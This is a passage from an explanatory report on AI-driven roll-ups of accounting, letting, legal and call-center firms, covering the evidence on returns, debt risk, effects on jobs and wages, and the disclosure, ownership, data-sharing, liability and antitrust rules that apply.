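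The founders Patwa spoke to advise buyers to reduce these risks by starting with a firm whose leaders want AI and will forgive mistakes. They also suggest beginning with the tools that staff see every day and leaving the old system underneath in place for a while. The old system often contains exceptions that nobody has written down, and the firm can go back to it if the new software fails.

Patwa also recommends that every firm in the group work the same way, which makes the software simpler to build. That could conflict with what buyers tell sellers. Current, for example, says its firms keep control of their own leadership. A managing partner who has prepared tax returns one way for 20 years may join on those terms and then refuse to change.

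Good preparation can make combining firms manageable, but it still takes time. A buyer is more likely to turn savings into profit if it waits for results from its first few firms before buying dozens more, though its investors may be impatient.

### How earlier roll-ups performed

Private equity funds have often done well from roll-ups. BCG's *How Private Equity Firms Fuel Next-Level Value Creation* reports that buy-and-build deals returned an average of 31.6% a year, compared with 23.1% for deals in which the fund bought a single company.

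Hammer and colleagues found higher returns too. They studied the prices of 3,399 buyouts from 1997 to 2020 and used private records from a European investor to see where the profits came from. Companies in buy-and-build deals increased their sales faster than those in other buyouts, and their multiples rose more, but their EBITDA margins didn't improve any faster.

The private equity professionals explained that selling more services to the combined group's clients was fairly easy, while cost savings took longer and were harder to achieve. The small firms they added also tended to be less profitable than the platform company. Hammer and colleagues note that funds may sell before the savings arrive, and cite another study that did find higher profitability after such deals.

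Higher margins have generally contributed little to private equity profits. *The Private Equity Value Creation Report* (2025), by the data company Gain, covers over 10,000 investments and attributes 54% of their increase in value to revenue growth, 32% to higher multiples and only 14% to higher margins. AI roll-ups therefore depend heavily on what has usually been the smallest source of profit. Earlier owners had no tool that could do an accountant's work, so this record may not apply to AI roll-ups, but for the same reason past returns are weak evidence that the new plan will work.

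Individual roll-ups have done better. Segal and Harrison (2025) report in *QXO* that two of the largest companies Brad Jacobs bought for the logistics company XPO doubled their profitability within three years. This shows that such gains are possible, but they may not be typical because Jacobs is an unusually experienced buyer.

In *Corporate Governance, Incentives, and Industry Consolidations*, Brown, Dittmar and Servaes (2005) studied roll-ups from the 1990s that went public on the same day they combined several private firms. These companies performed about as well as others in their trades, but their shares did badly because investors had paid too much for them.

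The University of Michigan's *Consolidating companies do better if founders stay involved* (2004) describes a study of 47 companies that went public between 1994 and 1998. Share returns were higher where the founders of the acquired firms owned more of the new company and held more seats on its board. That may be because the founders of better firms chose to keep more shares, but the result still supports paying sellers partly in equity, as General Catalyst's companies do.

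Johnston and Madura (2002), in *The Performance of Roll‐Up Initial Public Offerings*, reached a more favorable result, finding that roll-ups did less badly over the long run than other newly listed companies. Both studies could be right, because new listings as a group had performed poorly.

Füss, Morkoetter and colleagues (2025) examined 1,592 purchases by 344 private equity funds between 1999 and 2018, and found that funds earned less when they paid higher multiples. Funds that paid more had less to gain from selling at a higher multiple than they paid, and had to rely more on EBITDA growth.

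### Thrasio and Constellation Software

Thrasio, which bought brands that sold goods on Amazon, shows how quickly a roll-up can collapse. It owed $855 million under its main credit facility when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Simpson Thacher (2024), a law firm that represented one of the lenders. The lenders received new debt and shares in the reorganized company. Bloomberg Law's *Thrasio Files for Chapter 11 in Bid to Restructure Its Debt* (2024) reported that the company aimed to cut about $495 million of debt.

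According to ElevenFlo's AI-assisted digest of the court filings, a valuation expert estimated that Thrasio was worth $470 million to $650 million, less than it owed. The earlier shareholders lost their entire investment. ElevenFlo also reports that Thrasio had about $425 million of excess inventory at the end of 2022 and used more than 40 logistics companies, when two or three would have been normal.

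An AI roll-up of accounting firms is unlikely to fail in quite the same way, because the firms don't hold unsold goods and their clients need a tax return every year. But it could easily end up with 40 software suppliers, and it could borrow against growth that never comes.

Constellation Software, one of Bhargava's models, has lasted much longer. It went public in 2006, according to Morningstar's *Constellation Software Inc*. Quality Equities (2026), an investment newsletter, puts the return to Constellation's shareholders at roughly 30% a year for two decades. At that rate, $1,000 would have grown to about $190,000.

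Constellation sets a minimum expected return for each purchase and bases bonuses on return on capital as well as growth, according to *Constellation Software's 2026 AGM* by The Compounding Tortoise. An AI roll-up could copy both rules, which would help with another problem Friedman describes, that companies reward their deal teams for closing purchases whether or not the businesses do well afterward.

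Constellation's way of running its businesses is much harder for an AI roll-up to copy. Constellation mostly leaves its businesses alone, so it doesn't have to combine their records, but an AI roll-up has to change how its firms work to save anything. Constellation also buys software companies, which usually need fewer people for each dollar of revenue than accounting practices do.

Even Constellation's future is uncertain. In May 2026, its shares were 52% below their high, according to Quality Equities. Management had said on an earnings call that AI had so far neither increased nor reduced the revenue of its existing businesses, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Constellation Software 4Q'25 Update*. The company now assesses the risk that AI will disrupt each business it considers buying, its president said (MarketBeat, 2026).

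Roll-ups may also need patient investors. Friedman points out that venture capitalists want their money back in seven to ten years, while successful roll-ups can take decades. A permanent owner like Thrive Holdings has no deadline for selling its firms, but its own investors may not want to wait decades for a return.

### Debt and the slowdown in IT deals

Debt can make a fall in earnings more damaging. Suppose a group of firms earns $2 million a year in EBITDA and has borrowed $8 million at 8% interest. It pays $640,000 a year in interest and has $1.36 million left. If competition reduces EBITDA by 20%, to $1.6 million, the amount left falls by 29%, to $960,000. If the interest rate also rises to 10%, the amount left falls to $800,000, 41% less than before.

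The group's debt has meanwhile risen from four times EBITDA to five, although it hasn't borrowed more. Loan agreements often limit this ratio. A group that exceeds the limit may have to sell a firm or give its lenders shares, even if its software would have paid off a year later.

Borrowing became a bigger concern in 2026. The number of deals for IT service companies fell 8% from the second quarter to the third and was down 11% year over year (Fairfield, 2026, *IT Services M&A Slows, But Buyers Remain Hungry For MSPs*). John Holland, an investment banker who works on such deals, told Fairfield he guessed that rising interest rates had squeezed private equity funds. He expected the number of deals to stay flat or fall further before it recovered.

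Holland also said demand for managed service providers was as strong as ever, and that there were still considerably more deals than in 2018 and 2019. He earns his living from such sales, so he has a reason to sound confident. The slowdown doesn't show that buyers have lost faith in AI.

Higher interest rates could help some AI roll-ups. Shield has money from Thrive Holdings, so it may face fewer rival bids if its competitors rely more on loans. Higher rates are a bigger risk for Dwelly and Long Lake, which have both arranged large amounts of debt, though part of Long Lake's has a fixed rate.

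A roll-up can protect itself by borrowing less and refusing to overpay. If the group in the example had borrowed only $4 million, twice its EBITDA, it would have had $1.2 million left after the same bad year instead of $800,000. QXO, the building materials company that Jacobs founded in 2023, aims to keep its debt at one to two times EBITDA, Segal and Harrison report. In 2025 it offered $95.20 a share for a wallboard distributor and walked away when a Home Depot subsidiary offered $110.

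### Has an AI roll-up failed yet?

As of early December 2026, no AI roll-up was widely known to have gone bankrupt or sold off its firms. Most of these companies are private, though, so one in trouble could stop buying or quietly sell a few firms without outsiders noticing.

Robin AI's trouble shows that combining AI with a service team doesn't guarantee a profit. The startup wasn't a roll-up, but it used AI to review contracts and also had a team that did legal work for clients. After layoffs and a failed attempt to raise money, it sold that team to Scissero, a British law firm that uses AI, and was reportedly facing insolvency, according to *Scissero Acquires Robin AI’s Managed Legal Services Amid Reported Insolvency Pressures*.

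Crescendo has changed course, though it has not failed. It now sells its software through the outsourcer Alorica. If that works better than buying more call centers, it would support Benaich and Mrkšić's advice to own the software and leave the service to others.

The lack of failures is weak evidence that the business model works, because the companies are young. Thrasio lasted more than five years before it went bankrupt. Long Lake was three years old in 2026, and Thrive Holdings had been independent for about a year.

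## What happens to the people who work there?

Suppose AI frees 15% of the working hours at a service firm with 100 employees, as at the imaginary firm bought for $12 million. Those hours equal 15 full-time jobs. The owner could lay off 15 people, not replace the next 15 who leave, take on about 18% more work with the same staff, or let everyone work a shorter week.

If a tenth of the staff quit or retire each year and aren't replaced, a firm of 100 people would shrink to 85 in about a year and a half without layoffs. Current staff would keep their jobs, but there would be no openings for anyone else. Taking on more work would protect both current staff and job seekers, if the firm can find enough clients. A shorter week at the same pay would benefit the staff but cost the owner money. The buyers have publicly promised to serve more clients, but not to shorten the week.

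### What the buyers have said and done

As of early December 2026, there were no widely known layoffs at Current, Dwelly, Crescendo or Amex GBT since their new owners or AI arrived. This is weak evidence that jobs are safe, because a 12-person practice that lets two people go rarely makes the news, and a firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce.

Lifshits told Kahn that Dwelly wants to make agency staff more effective, not replace them. A seller quoted in The Negotiator's *Lettings proptech Dwelly buys second letting agency this year* said that agencies keep their names, offices and current teams. That describes the arrangement at the time of the sale, and staff who leave later might not be replaced. But Dwelly's hiring forecast in February fits the promise, since it kept the number of staff per home the same.

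Crescendo's workforce may have shrunk. PartnerHero brought 3,000 support staff to the company in October 2024, but Crescendo's profile on the jobs site Built In lists 2,077 employees in total. The profile may be out of date or leave out contractors, and Crescendo may have lost clients, so the gap doesn't show that AI replaced staff. The executive who took PartnerHero into the company wrote in an article for Crescendo (2025) that AI would augment human agents rather than replace them. Alorica can now supply agents to Crescendo's clients, so Crescendo could employ fewer people even if its clients needed as many agents as before.

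Long Lake likewise says it uses freed time to serve more customers rather than to cut jobs. The 5% job cuts that American Express, the card issuer, announced in October 2026 aren't evidence about Long Lake, because American Express had by then sold its stake in Long Lake's company Amex GBT. American Express announced the cuts while removing layers of management to prepare for AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers*.

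Future headcounts at Amex GBT and at RFA, Titan's IT provider, will be a better test than promises. Current's headcount will be less useful because the company keeps buying firms.

Some jobs are at risk even if the AI fails. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group that tracks layoffs at private equity-owned companies, found that many of the 2026 cuts followed acquisitions that left the combined company with two people for the same job. Numica, for example, takes over running the office, so the sale may put an office manager's job at greater risk than an accountant's.

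Layoffs can also help pay for AI before it saves any time. The research firm Gartner found that 31% of customer service leaders had made AI-related layoffs or planned to, Outsource Accelerator reported. The most common reason was to free up money to invest in AI, not that AI had fully taken over the work.

### Jobs after private equity buyouts

Researchers have studied ordinary private equity buyouts for decades. The most detailed US study, *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025), matched buyout records to census data on employers. Its main analysis follows about 3,600 companies bought between 1980 and 2011 and compares each with companies in the same industry, of similar size and age, that private equity never bought.

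On average, buyouts had no clear effect on the number of jobs after two years, but the results differed greatly between kinds of deal. The table shows employment at bought-out companies compared with similar companies. The last two columns leave out jobs that a company gained or lost by buying or selling businesses after the buyout.

| Owner before the buyout | After two years | After two years, without later deals | After five years, without later deals |
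|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | 14.9% more jobs | 4.7% more | No clear change |
| Stock market shareholders | 11.9% fewer | 10.6% fewer | No clear change |
| A larger company selling a division | No clear change | 5.3% fewer | 6.0% fewer |
| Another private equity fund | 10.6% more | 6.6% more | No clear change |

Most firms that AI roll-ups buy belong in the first row, and Amex GBT belongs in the second. The first row is less encouraging than it looks, because about two-thirds of the increase came from buying more businesses. Buying a business adds its existing employees to the roll-up's headcount without creating jobs.

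Davis and colleagues also followed the workplaces that each company owned at the time of the buyout, even if they were later sold. Over five years, employment at these workplaces fell by about 8% compared with similar ones. This measure leaves out new offices the company opened, which explains much of the difference from the company totals. But someone who already works at an acquired office may care more about that office than about a new one in another city.

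In an earlier study, *Private Equity and Employment*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues followed 3,200 companies after buyouts. Jobs at the companies' existing workplaces fell by 3% over two years and 6% over five, compared with similar workplaces. The losses were concentrated in buyouts of listed companies and in sectors that included services. AI roll-ups buy almost only service firms, so their workers may face similar losses.

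In the 2025 paper, employment rose over the first two years after takeovers of firms that already had private owners, but critics often cite only the losses. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, for example, cites a 2019 study by researchers at Harvard and Chicago, apparently a draft of the same paper, as showing that private equity takeovers cause significant job losses.

Davis and colleagues also found slower job growth at companies whose buyers had expanded, and suggest that busy managers gave each company less attention. But the result depends on how they measured expansion. Job growth, leaving out later deals, was about four percentage points lower at companies whose buyers had done unusually well with previous funds, which lets them raise more money. It was only 0.1 points lower at companies whose buyers had simply made more deals. So the study gives little reason to think that buying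 many firms reduces employment by itself.

### Pay after buyouts

Average earnings per worker fell by 1.7% after buyouts, largely erasing the higher pay these companies had offered before, according to the abstract of the 2019 draft in Marginal Revolution's *The economic effects of private equity buyouts* (2019). The published paper discusses pay only in an appendix because changes in managers' pay seem to have strongly influenced the average. The 1.7% fall could therefore mean slightly lower pay for everyone or much lower pay for a few executives.

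Studies that follow individual workers can separate the two. Isen, Richmond and colleagues used US tax records and found that existing employees were less likely to have a job and earned less after a buyout, but these losses disappeared within a decade. Only older workers, higher-paid workers and managers had large, lasting losses. A significant part of those losses came from owners who also worked at the company, and they made very large gains from the sale.

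Numica, for example, buys practices from accountants who want to retire. If an owner sells the practice and then works two days a week, their earnings fall sharply, but they have hardly suffered. A 58-year-old senior accountant who doesn't own any of the practice has much more to lose, because they may earn a high salary for knowledge that the new owner hopes to put into software.

*Private Equity and Workers* (Herkenhoff, Lerner and colleagues, 2025) also found lower wages after buyouts, but the losses were similar for managers and top earners. It found no sign that new owners used their power as a large local employer to hold down pay. The newsletter Capitol Dispatch, apparently drawing on this study, reports in *Private Equity Drags Wages Down, Drives Unemployment Up* that workers at acquired companies were 1% less likely to have a job after one year and 2% less likely after three, and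 that those who left lost the most pay. These average effects are small, but workers who lose their jobs are hurt far more than the average.

### Why an AI roll-up could be different

The companies in the first row of the table averaged about 800 employees, many times the size of a typical accounting practice or letting agency, and their buyers had no software that could prepare a tax return. Across all the buyouts, more than 80% of the estimated gain in revenue per worker came from faster revenue growth, and the rest from larger workforce cuts. An AI roll-up aims to reduce the labor each piece of work requires, so it has to grow much faster to keep everyone employed.

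If AI saves 30% of all labor, a firm needs 43% more work to keep the same staff busy. At General Catalyst's target of 10 to 20% growth a year, that would take about two to four years. But the target includes revenue from acquired firms, which bring their own employees. Growth from new clients alone could take much longer, and an owner under pressure from lenders might cut jobs before then.

An owner with little debt and no plan to sell can be more patient. Jobs are probably safest at an accounting practice that turns clients away, and least safe at a call center whose clients want a lower bill.

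### What people do all day

An accountant at an acquired firm now does less data entry and spends more time checking drafts, handling unusual cases and talking to clients. Pulse 2.0 reported that staff at Dwelly supervise AI agents and advise landlords and tenants. Many people would prefer this work to data entry, but it can also be more tiring.

A support agent who handles 30 easy requests a day at six minutes each and ten hard ones at 24 minutes each works seven hours. If AI takes all the easy requests, the agent can handle 17 or 18 hard ones in that time. The employer gets more of the hard requests done, but the agent no longer has quick tasks like password resets as a break between angry customers.

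In Rogelberg (2026), *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky warned of a kind of "AI brain fry" among employees who have to handle too many cases. If an employer pays per chat, as Alibaba does, and AI leaves employees only the long chats, they also earn less per hour unless the rate per chat goes up.

### How will juniors learn?

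Junior accountants traditionally learn by preparing simple returns. After a few hundred, they know that a missing 1099 form probably means a forgotten bank account. Software that prepares the simple returns takes away this practice, but the firm still needs people who can spot the software's mistakes.

The consequences of hiring fewer juniors could take years to appear. Suppose a firm needs two new senior accountants a year, and one in three juniors stays long enough to be promoted. The firm then has to hire six juniors a year. If AI leaves enough simple work for only three, the firm saves three salaries now but gets one fewer senior accountant than it needs each year, starting perhaps eight years later.

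Buyers can reply that too few juniors are entering accounting anyway. If a firm can find only three juniors, AI does work that nobody was available to do. This is a good answer to the fear that AI takes juniors' jobs, but the shortage also makes training more urgent, because the firm would struggle to replace any of the three.

Juniors would get practice by preparing some tax returns without seeing the AI's draft, which would also help check the software. If each junior did 20 returns a year this way, and each took three hours longer than with the AI, that would add 60 hours of work per junior a year. A permanent owner has more reason to pay for this than a fund that plans to sell in five years, although a trained accountant can leave for a competitor.

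Early signs suggest that employers in the wider economy are hiring fewer young people. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because employers hired fewer of them, the economist J.C. Punongbayan wrote in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The study didn't attribute the gap to AI. In November, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* covered a report that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because employers had not hired. Neither result is evidence about firms owned by AI roll-ups.

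### Call center workers abroad

PartnerHero hires in countries including Brazil, Honduras and the Philippines, according to the job board Remote First Jobs. The Philippines has the most at stake, since its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, The Straits Times reported. Call centers and similar services accounted for 1.68 million of those jobs, about 60,000 more than a year earlier.

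Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping the industry grow. In a blog post that Rogelberg covered, he wrote that companies serve more customers and open more support channels when each conversation costs less. He also pointed to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India since 2021, but this is weaker evidence because both economies were recovering from the pandemic.

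The argument depends on how much demand grows. If AI makes agents 15% more productive, employers need 15% more work to keep them all. If AI handles half of all requests on its own, the number of requests has to double to keep the same agents busy. Slok's figures show that demand has kept up so far, but they don't show that it could keep up with the resolution rates Crescendo reports.

Low wages also protect these jobs, though less so at an AI roll-up. Filipino call center workers earn from about $243 to more than $1,900 a month, according to Rogelberg. Someone who earns $500 a month and handles four requests an hour costs about 78 cents a request in wages. That is less than the $1.25 Crescendo was charging for each request its AI solved, so an outsourcer might see little reason to buy the software. But Crescendo itself pays only what the software costs to run, which may be much less than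 78 cents a request.

The industry had aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan calculated that the old target required the workforce to grow 9.6% a year, while the new one requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025. The old target may simply have been too ambitious. But Ammachchi reported in July that revenue was rising while job growth slowed (*The Philippine Paradox*, 2026). In September, the outgoing head of the industry association said its strategy had shifted from adding workers to developing skills for AI and higher-value work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

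Workers can lose their jobs even while the industry grows. Castor reports in *TTEC calls Philippine layoffs ‘need-based’ as workers push back* that a Philippine workers' group estimated the US outsourcer TTEC had cut at least 1,500 jobs, and that more than 60 employees on its Verizon account filed a complaint for illegal dismissal in May 2026. TTEC said its staffing followed clients' needs and that it obeyed the law. Neither side named AI as the cause, and TTEC isn't an AI roll-up, but the dispute shows how much these workers' jobs depend on decisions by a client in another country.

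Proposed US rules also threaten call center jobs in the Philippines. A bipartisan bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from moving call center work abroad, and clients might delay expanding in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. If hiring there slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from AI.

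## What are clients told, and which rules apply?

When Numica buys an accounting practice, it tells the clients about the sale, and many states also require their consent. Numica's chief executive, Slava Orekoff, told Gioino that the consent letters for its most recent deal went out two hours after closing. Clients can object to the new owner, but Numica generally doesn't tell them that AI does much of the work, so they may not know about the change that most affects their tax returns.

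### Is AI like a calculator?

Orekoff compares the AI to a calculator or Excel, and asks whether clients care if their accountant uses those. The comparison has some merit, because accountants have long used tax software without announcing it, and a CPA still reviews and signs Numica's work.

But unlike a calculator, Numica's software may be wrong up to one time in ten when it categorizes transactions. Categorizing also takes judgment that arithmetic doesn't, such as whether an oven is equipment or supplies, and some AI systems send bank records to another company. Orekoff admitted that some clients might leave if they knew about the AI, because people are scared of what they don't understand. If clients would leave over this information, it matters to them, even if their fears are mistaken.

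The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has moved closer to expecting disclosure. On June 24, 2026, its Office of Professional Responsibility, which oversees the conduct of tax practitioners, published introductory guidelines on AI. Under the guidelines, as quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, firms' billing should "disclose, in general or specific terms as needed, the AI activities performed", so a line on the invoice might be enough. The guidelines interpret existing rules rather than add new ones, so a practice that never mentions AI hasn't necessarily broken any.

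Investors may find the advice on fees more awkward, because they buy practices mainly to keep the savings from AI. The office wants practitioners to pass those savings on to clients, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use*. The underlying rule bans only an "unconscionable fee", but the office warned that billing for hours nobody worked may break it. A practice that charges a fixed $1,500 for a return is probably safer than one that bills ten hours for seven hours of work, because it doesn't bill by the hour.

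The IRS may expand its AI guidance. The Tax Adviser reported that the agency's Advisory Council has asked it to revisit the guidance and add more on protecting taxpayers' information. *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses*, an opinion article from Bloomberg Government, called for mandatory disclosure.

### Who may own an accounting firm?

US states generally let a firm perform audits only if licensed accountants own most of it. Investors work within this rule by splitting the firm in two. The accountants keep an audit firm, and the investor buys into a separate services company that does the tax and consulting work. The services company usually employs most of the staff and charges the audit firm for people, offices and software. The profession calls this arrangement an alternative practice structure. Orekoff wrote in September 2026 that almost half of the 30 largest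 US accounting firms had such a structure or some private equity investment.

The split affects who gains from AI. If software saves time on tax returns, the services company keeps the savings and the investor shares in them directly. If it saves time on audits, who gains depends on how the audit firm pays the services company. A services company that charges the audit firm by the hour for staff would lose income when audits get faster, much as an outsourcer does.

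### Can the auditor stay independent?

An auditor has to be independent of the companies it audits, because banks and investors rely on its opinion. Suppose a fund owns the services company that an audit firm depends on for staff and software, and also owns a chain of dental clinics. If the firm audited the clinics, it would be judging a business its own backer owns.

The American Institute of CPAs first adopted guidance on these structures in 2000 and is now revising it. Its ethics committee published a draft on December 29, 2025, after a discussion paper drew 36 comment letters, according to Winston & Strawn's *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments* (2026). The draft would require firms to tell clients which services come from the audit firm and which from the other company. The law firm also warned that a fund with a controlling investment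 could substantially limit the audit firm's ability to serve other companies the fund owns.

In August the committee discussed a revised version and a new ban on audit clients investing in their auditor's firm, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. Such a ban might matter to Thrive Holdings, whose shareholders include OpenAI and SoftBank, though neither is likely to be a regional practice's audit client. On November 16, 2026, the committee asked for comments on a new draft, according to the AICPA website. The new rules were still a proposal as of early December.

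State boards, which license accountants, are looking at the issue too. The January agenda of the South Dakota Board of Accountancy (2026) included the first draft and a white paper on private equity from the state boards' national association.

The drafts deal mainly with ownership. An investor can also influence an audit by supplying the AI and deciding how many hours the work should take. An auditor who has time to check only half of the software's output may be formally independent but still miss a fraud.

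### Law firms and the new Illinois law

Nearly all US states bar people who aren't lawyers from owning a law firm, so investors buy into a management services organization (MSO), which runs the firm's offices, technology and administration for a fee. In October 2026, the law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman set up an MSO to take investment reportedly valued at $700 million, according to Lewallen (2026), in *Kirkland and Weil advise as US insurance firm takes PE investment*.

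Illinois restricted such arrangements with a law that took effect on August 7, 2026, the day the governor signed it. Illinois was the second state to pass legislation of this kind, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that advises on MSO deals. One of the firm's partners has questioned whether the law is constitutional.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0801* still allows MSOs but bans them from interfering with lawyers' professional judgment. MSOs may not hire or dismiss lawyers and paralegals, control client records, or set productivity standards for legal staff. Nor may they charge a fee based directly or indirectly on the law firm's revenue or profit. The law firm must disclose the arrangement and its main terms in its client contracts. A violation can cost $10,000 or three times the client's losses, whichever is greater.

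These limits would make an AI roll-up of law firms much less attractive. Suppose an MSO's software raises a law firm's profit from $2 million to $3 million a year. The MSO can charge a fixed price for the software, but it can't take a share of the extra million. It also can't order each paralegal to handle twice as many cases, even though the plan may depend on that.

The law applies only to contracts signed since it took effect, and only to law firms that meet two tests. A firm must have less than $300 million in yearly revenue, and it must have earned more than half of its revenue from contingent fees (a share of what the client wins) in each of the past three years. The enacted text joins the tests with "and", so a firm that bills companies by the hour is not covered. A summary of an amendment on the legislature's page for the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5487* (2026), joins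 them with "or", which would cover many more firms.

Holland & Knight warned that the law's broad standards create uncertainty even for ordinary vendors. But advisers expect deals to continue, and in June they described the market as maturing rather than retreating, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *PE's Law Firm Roll-Up Strategy Faces New Guardrails, But Not Roadblocks* (2026).

### Sending a tax return to an AI system

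Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose or use a client's return information without permission, and a regulation lists the exceptions. The table is based on the official text in the IRS's *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer* (2016).

| What the practice does | Does federal law require the client's consent? |
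|---|---|
| Sends the file to a colleague at the same firm in the US to prepare the return | No |
| Has another US company put the figures on the return | No, if that company makes no decisions about the tax law |
| Asks another US firm whether an expense is deductible | Yes |
| Gives a contractor the data needed to test tax software | No, but everyone who receives it must get a written notice of the penalties |
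| Lets a contractor abroad view the file on a US server | Yes |
| Passes its records to the buyer when the practice is sold | No, though many states have their own consent rules |

The provisions in the table date from 2012 or earlier and don't mention AI. CustomsMobile (2026), a site that copies federal regulations, still listed the rule in February 2026.

A practice that runs AI on its own computers in the US may not be disclosing anything. If it sends documents to an AI company, the location of the servers and the task both matter. Copying $1,840 from an invoice into the field for repairs resembles the processing that the rule allows, but deciding whether replacing half a roof is a repair or an improvement means applying the law. If an outside company's AI makes that decision, the practice may need the client's consent, so having its own accountant decide can reduce the risk.

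The IRS guidelines add that practitioners should use only secure AI systems that their firm has approved. They also warn that an AI program might reuse one client's data to answer a question about another.

### Using returns to improve the software

Engineers improve Thrive's tax software by comparing its drafts with the returns that accountants filed. The exception for software testing could cover much of this work. In one of the regulation's examples, a firm gives a contractor data from randomly chosen clients to test how reliable its tax software is. The firm breaks the rule only because it didn't give the contractor's employee the required notice.

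The exception covers only what the contractor needs for software that prepares tax returns. It would be much harder to justify using the same returns to train a general AI model for sale to other companies. The regulation also lets a practice compile anonymous statistics to manage its tax business, but this doesn't cover a collection of full returns.

Common ownership doesn't remove these limits. An accountant who prepares a client's return may use the information for other accounting work at the same firm, but affiliated firms aren't the same firm under the regulation. If two practices in a roll-up remain separate firms, one generally needs the client's consent to use a return prepared by the other in its own consulting work. Merging the practices would make sharing easier, but buyers often promise sellers that their firms will keep their identities.

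Consent must also be voluntary. With one exception, a practice can't refuse to serve clients who say no, so it may need to keep another way of preparing their returns.

The civil penalty for wrongly sharing returns is $250 per violation, up to $10,000 a year, according to Taylor's *When Is Consent Enough?*. A practice would reach that limit after 40 violations in a year, so it would face the same civil penalty for wrongly sharing 7,000 returns as for 40. The criminal penalties, up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000, are a stronger deterrent.

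### Who is liable when an AI-prepared return is wrong?

Suppose the AI misreads a landlord's $1,840 repair bill as $18,400 and the accountant misses the mistake. The landlord deducts $16,560 too much and, at a tax rate of 24%, pays $3,974 too little. If the IRS finds the error, the landlord owes the unpaid tax plus interest. A penalty for carelessness would normally add 20% of the unpaid tax, or about $795, though the IRS can waive it if the landlord gave the accountant complete records and relied on the accountant in good faith.

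The landlord can ask the practice to cover the penalty and interest, and sue for negligence if it refuses. The landlord usually still owes the tax, since a correct return would have required it. The accountant who signed can face separate IRS penalties for taking an unreasonable position or acting recklessly.

The IRS guidelines require practitioners to check the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, so blaming the software for an error won't help an accountant much. The people in charge of a firm's tax practice must also train staff, monitor the AI's accuracy and vet outside tools. They can face discipline if they fail to take reasonable steps because of willfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence.

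After a sale, a managing partner still answers to the IRS for these duties, but the new owner chooses the software and may decide how much time staff have for review. Unlike the partner, an investor who isn't a tax practitioner has no license to lose. A partner who sells therefore has good reason to ask for a contract that lets them stop using the software and makes the owner pay if it fails.

Owning the software also makes it harder for a roll-up to recover the cost of an error. An independent practice may have a claim against its vendor, if the contract allows one. A roll-up that built its own software can recover the money only from an insurer or the company that supplied the AI model, if at all.

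### Chatbots and tenants

The rules on customer service are clearer because the customer deals with the AI directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required suppliers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. Thomson Reuters reported that California, Colorado, Illinois and Utah have passed AI laws that deal partly with transparency. Utah's law requires a business to tell consumers they are dealing with AI if the consumers clearly ask. It also requires people in licensed occupations to disclose that they are using AI at the start of some high-risk conversations, such as those that involve collecting financial data and giving personal advice.

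If a shop uses Crescendo's AI to chat with European customers, Crescendo therefore has to make sure those customers know they are talking to AI. These laws generally don't require Numica to tell clients that AI drafted their tax return, because the clients talk to an accountant. Yet a mistake in a return might cost thousands of dollars, while a mistake in a shop's chat might cost $80.

British letting agents have few duties to disclose their use of AI but many other duties to tenants. In England, agents have to join a complaints scheme, protect clients' money and limit holding deposits to a week's rent. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 also bans agents in England from accepting offers above the advertised rent, or turning people away because they have children or receive benefits. Agents have to make sure that any screening software they use follows the same rules.

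UK data protection law matters most when software turns an applicant down without meaningful human involvement. If the decision has a significant effect, as being refused a home probably does, the agent must tell the applicant about it and let them challenge it and request a human review. At Dwelly, staff choose which applications go to the landlord about 80% of the time, so the safeguards could matter for some of the remaining 20%. But an applicant who is told only that the flat has gone won't know to ask for a review.

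### Why small purchases escape merger review

Buyers have to report large deals to US antitrust agencies before closing. In 2026 the basic threshold was $133.9 million, far above the price of an ordinary accounting practice. A roll-up could spend $600 million on 50 separate firms, at $12 million each, without reporting any of the purchases. The $6.3 billion purchase of Amex GBT was large enough that it had to be reported.

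The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department can still challenge a small deal, even after it closes. In their 2023 merger guidelines, they said they may examine a series of acquisitions together. In May 2024 they also asked the public for information about serial acquisitions across the economy.

The best-known case against a roll-up did not involve AI. In September 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, accusing it of buying more than a dozen anesthesia practices in Texas and then raising prices. It also sued Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that had created the company. A judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case in 2024 but let the claims against U.S. Anesthesia Partners continue. Welsh Carson later settled with the FTC and accepted limits on its role in the company.

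Most AI roll-ups are far from dominating a national market. Current's 50 or so firms would make up less than 0.1% of the 87,000 small accounting firms that Orekoff counts, although Current's firms are larger than average. Dwelly manages about 0.3% of Britain's rental homes. A local market is easier to dominate. For example, a company that owned three of a town's four letting agencies could raise its fees even with a tiny national share.

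In the UK, companies don't have to report mergers, but the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate if a deal is large enough or gives the buyer a high share of a local market. It has made veterinary chains sell some of the practices they bought. A buyer of letting agencies could face a similar order if it took over many of the agencies in one town.

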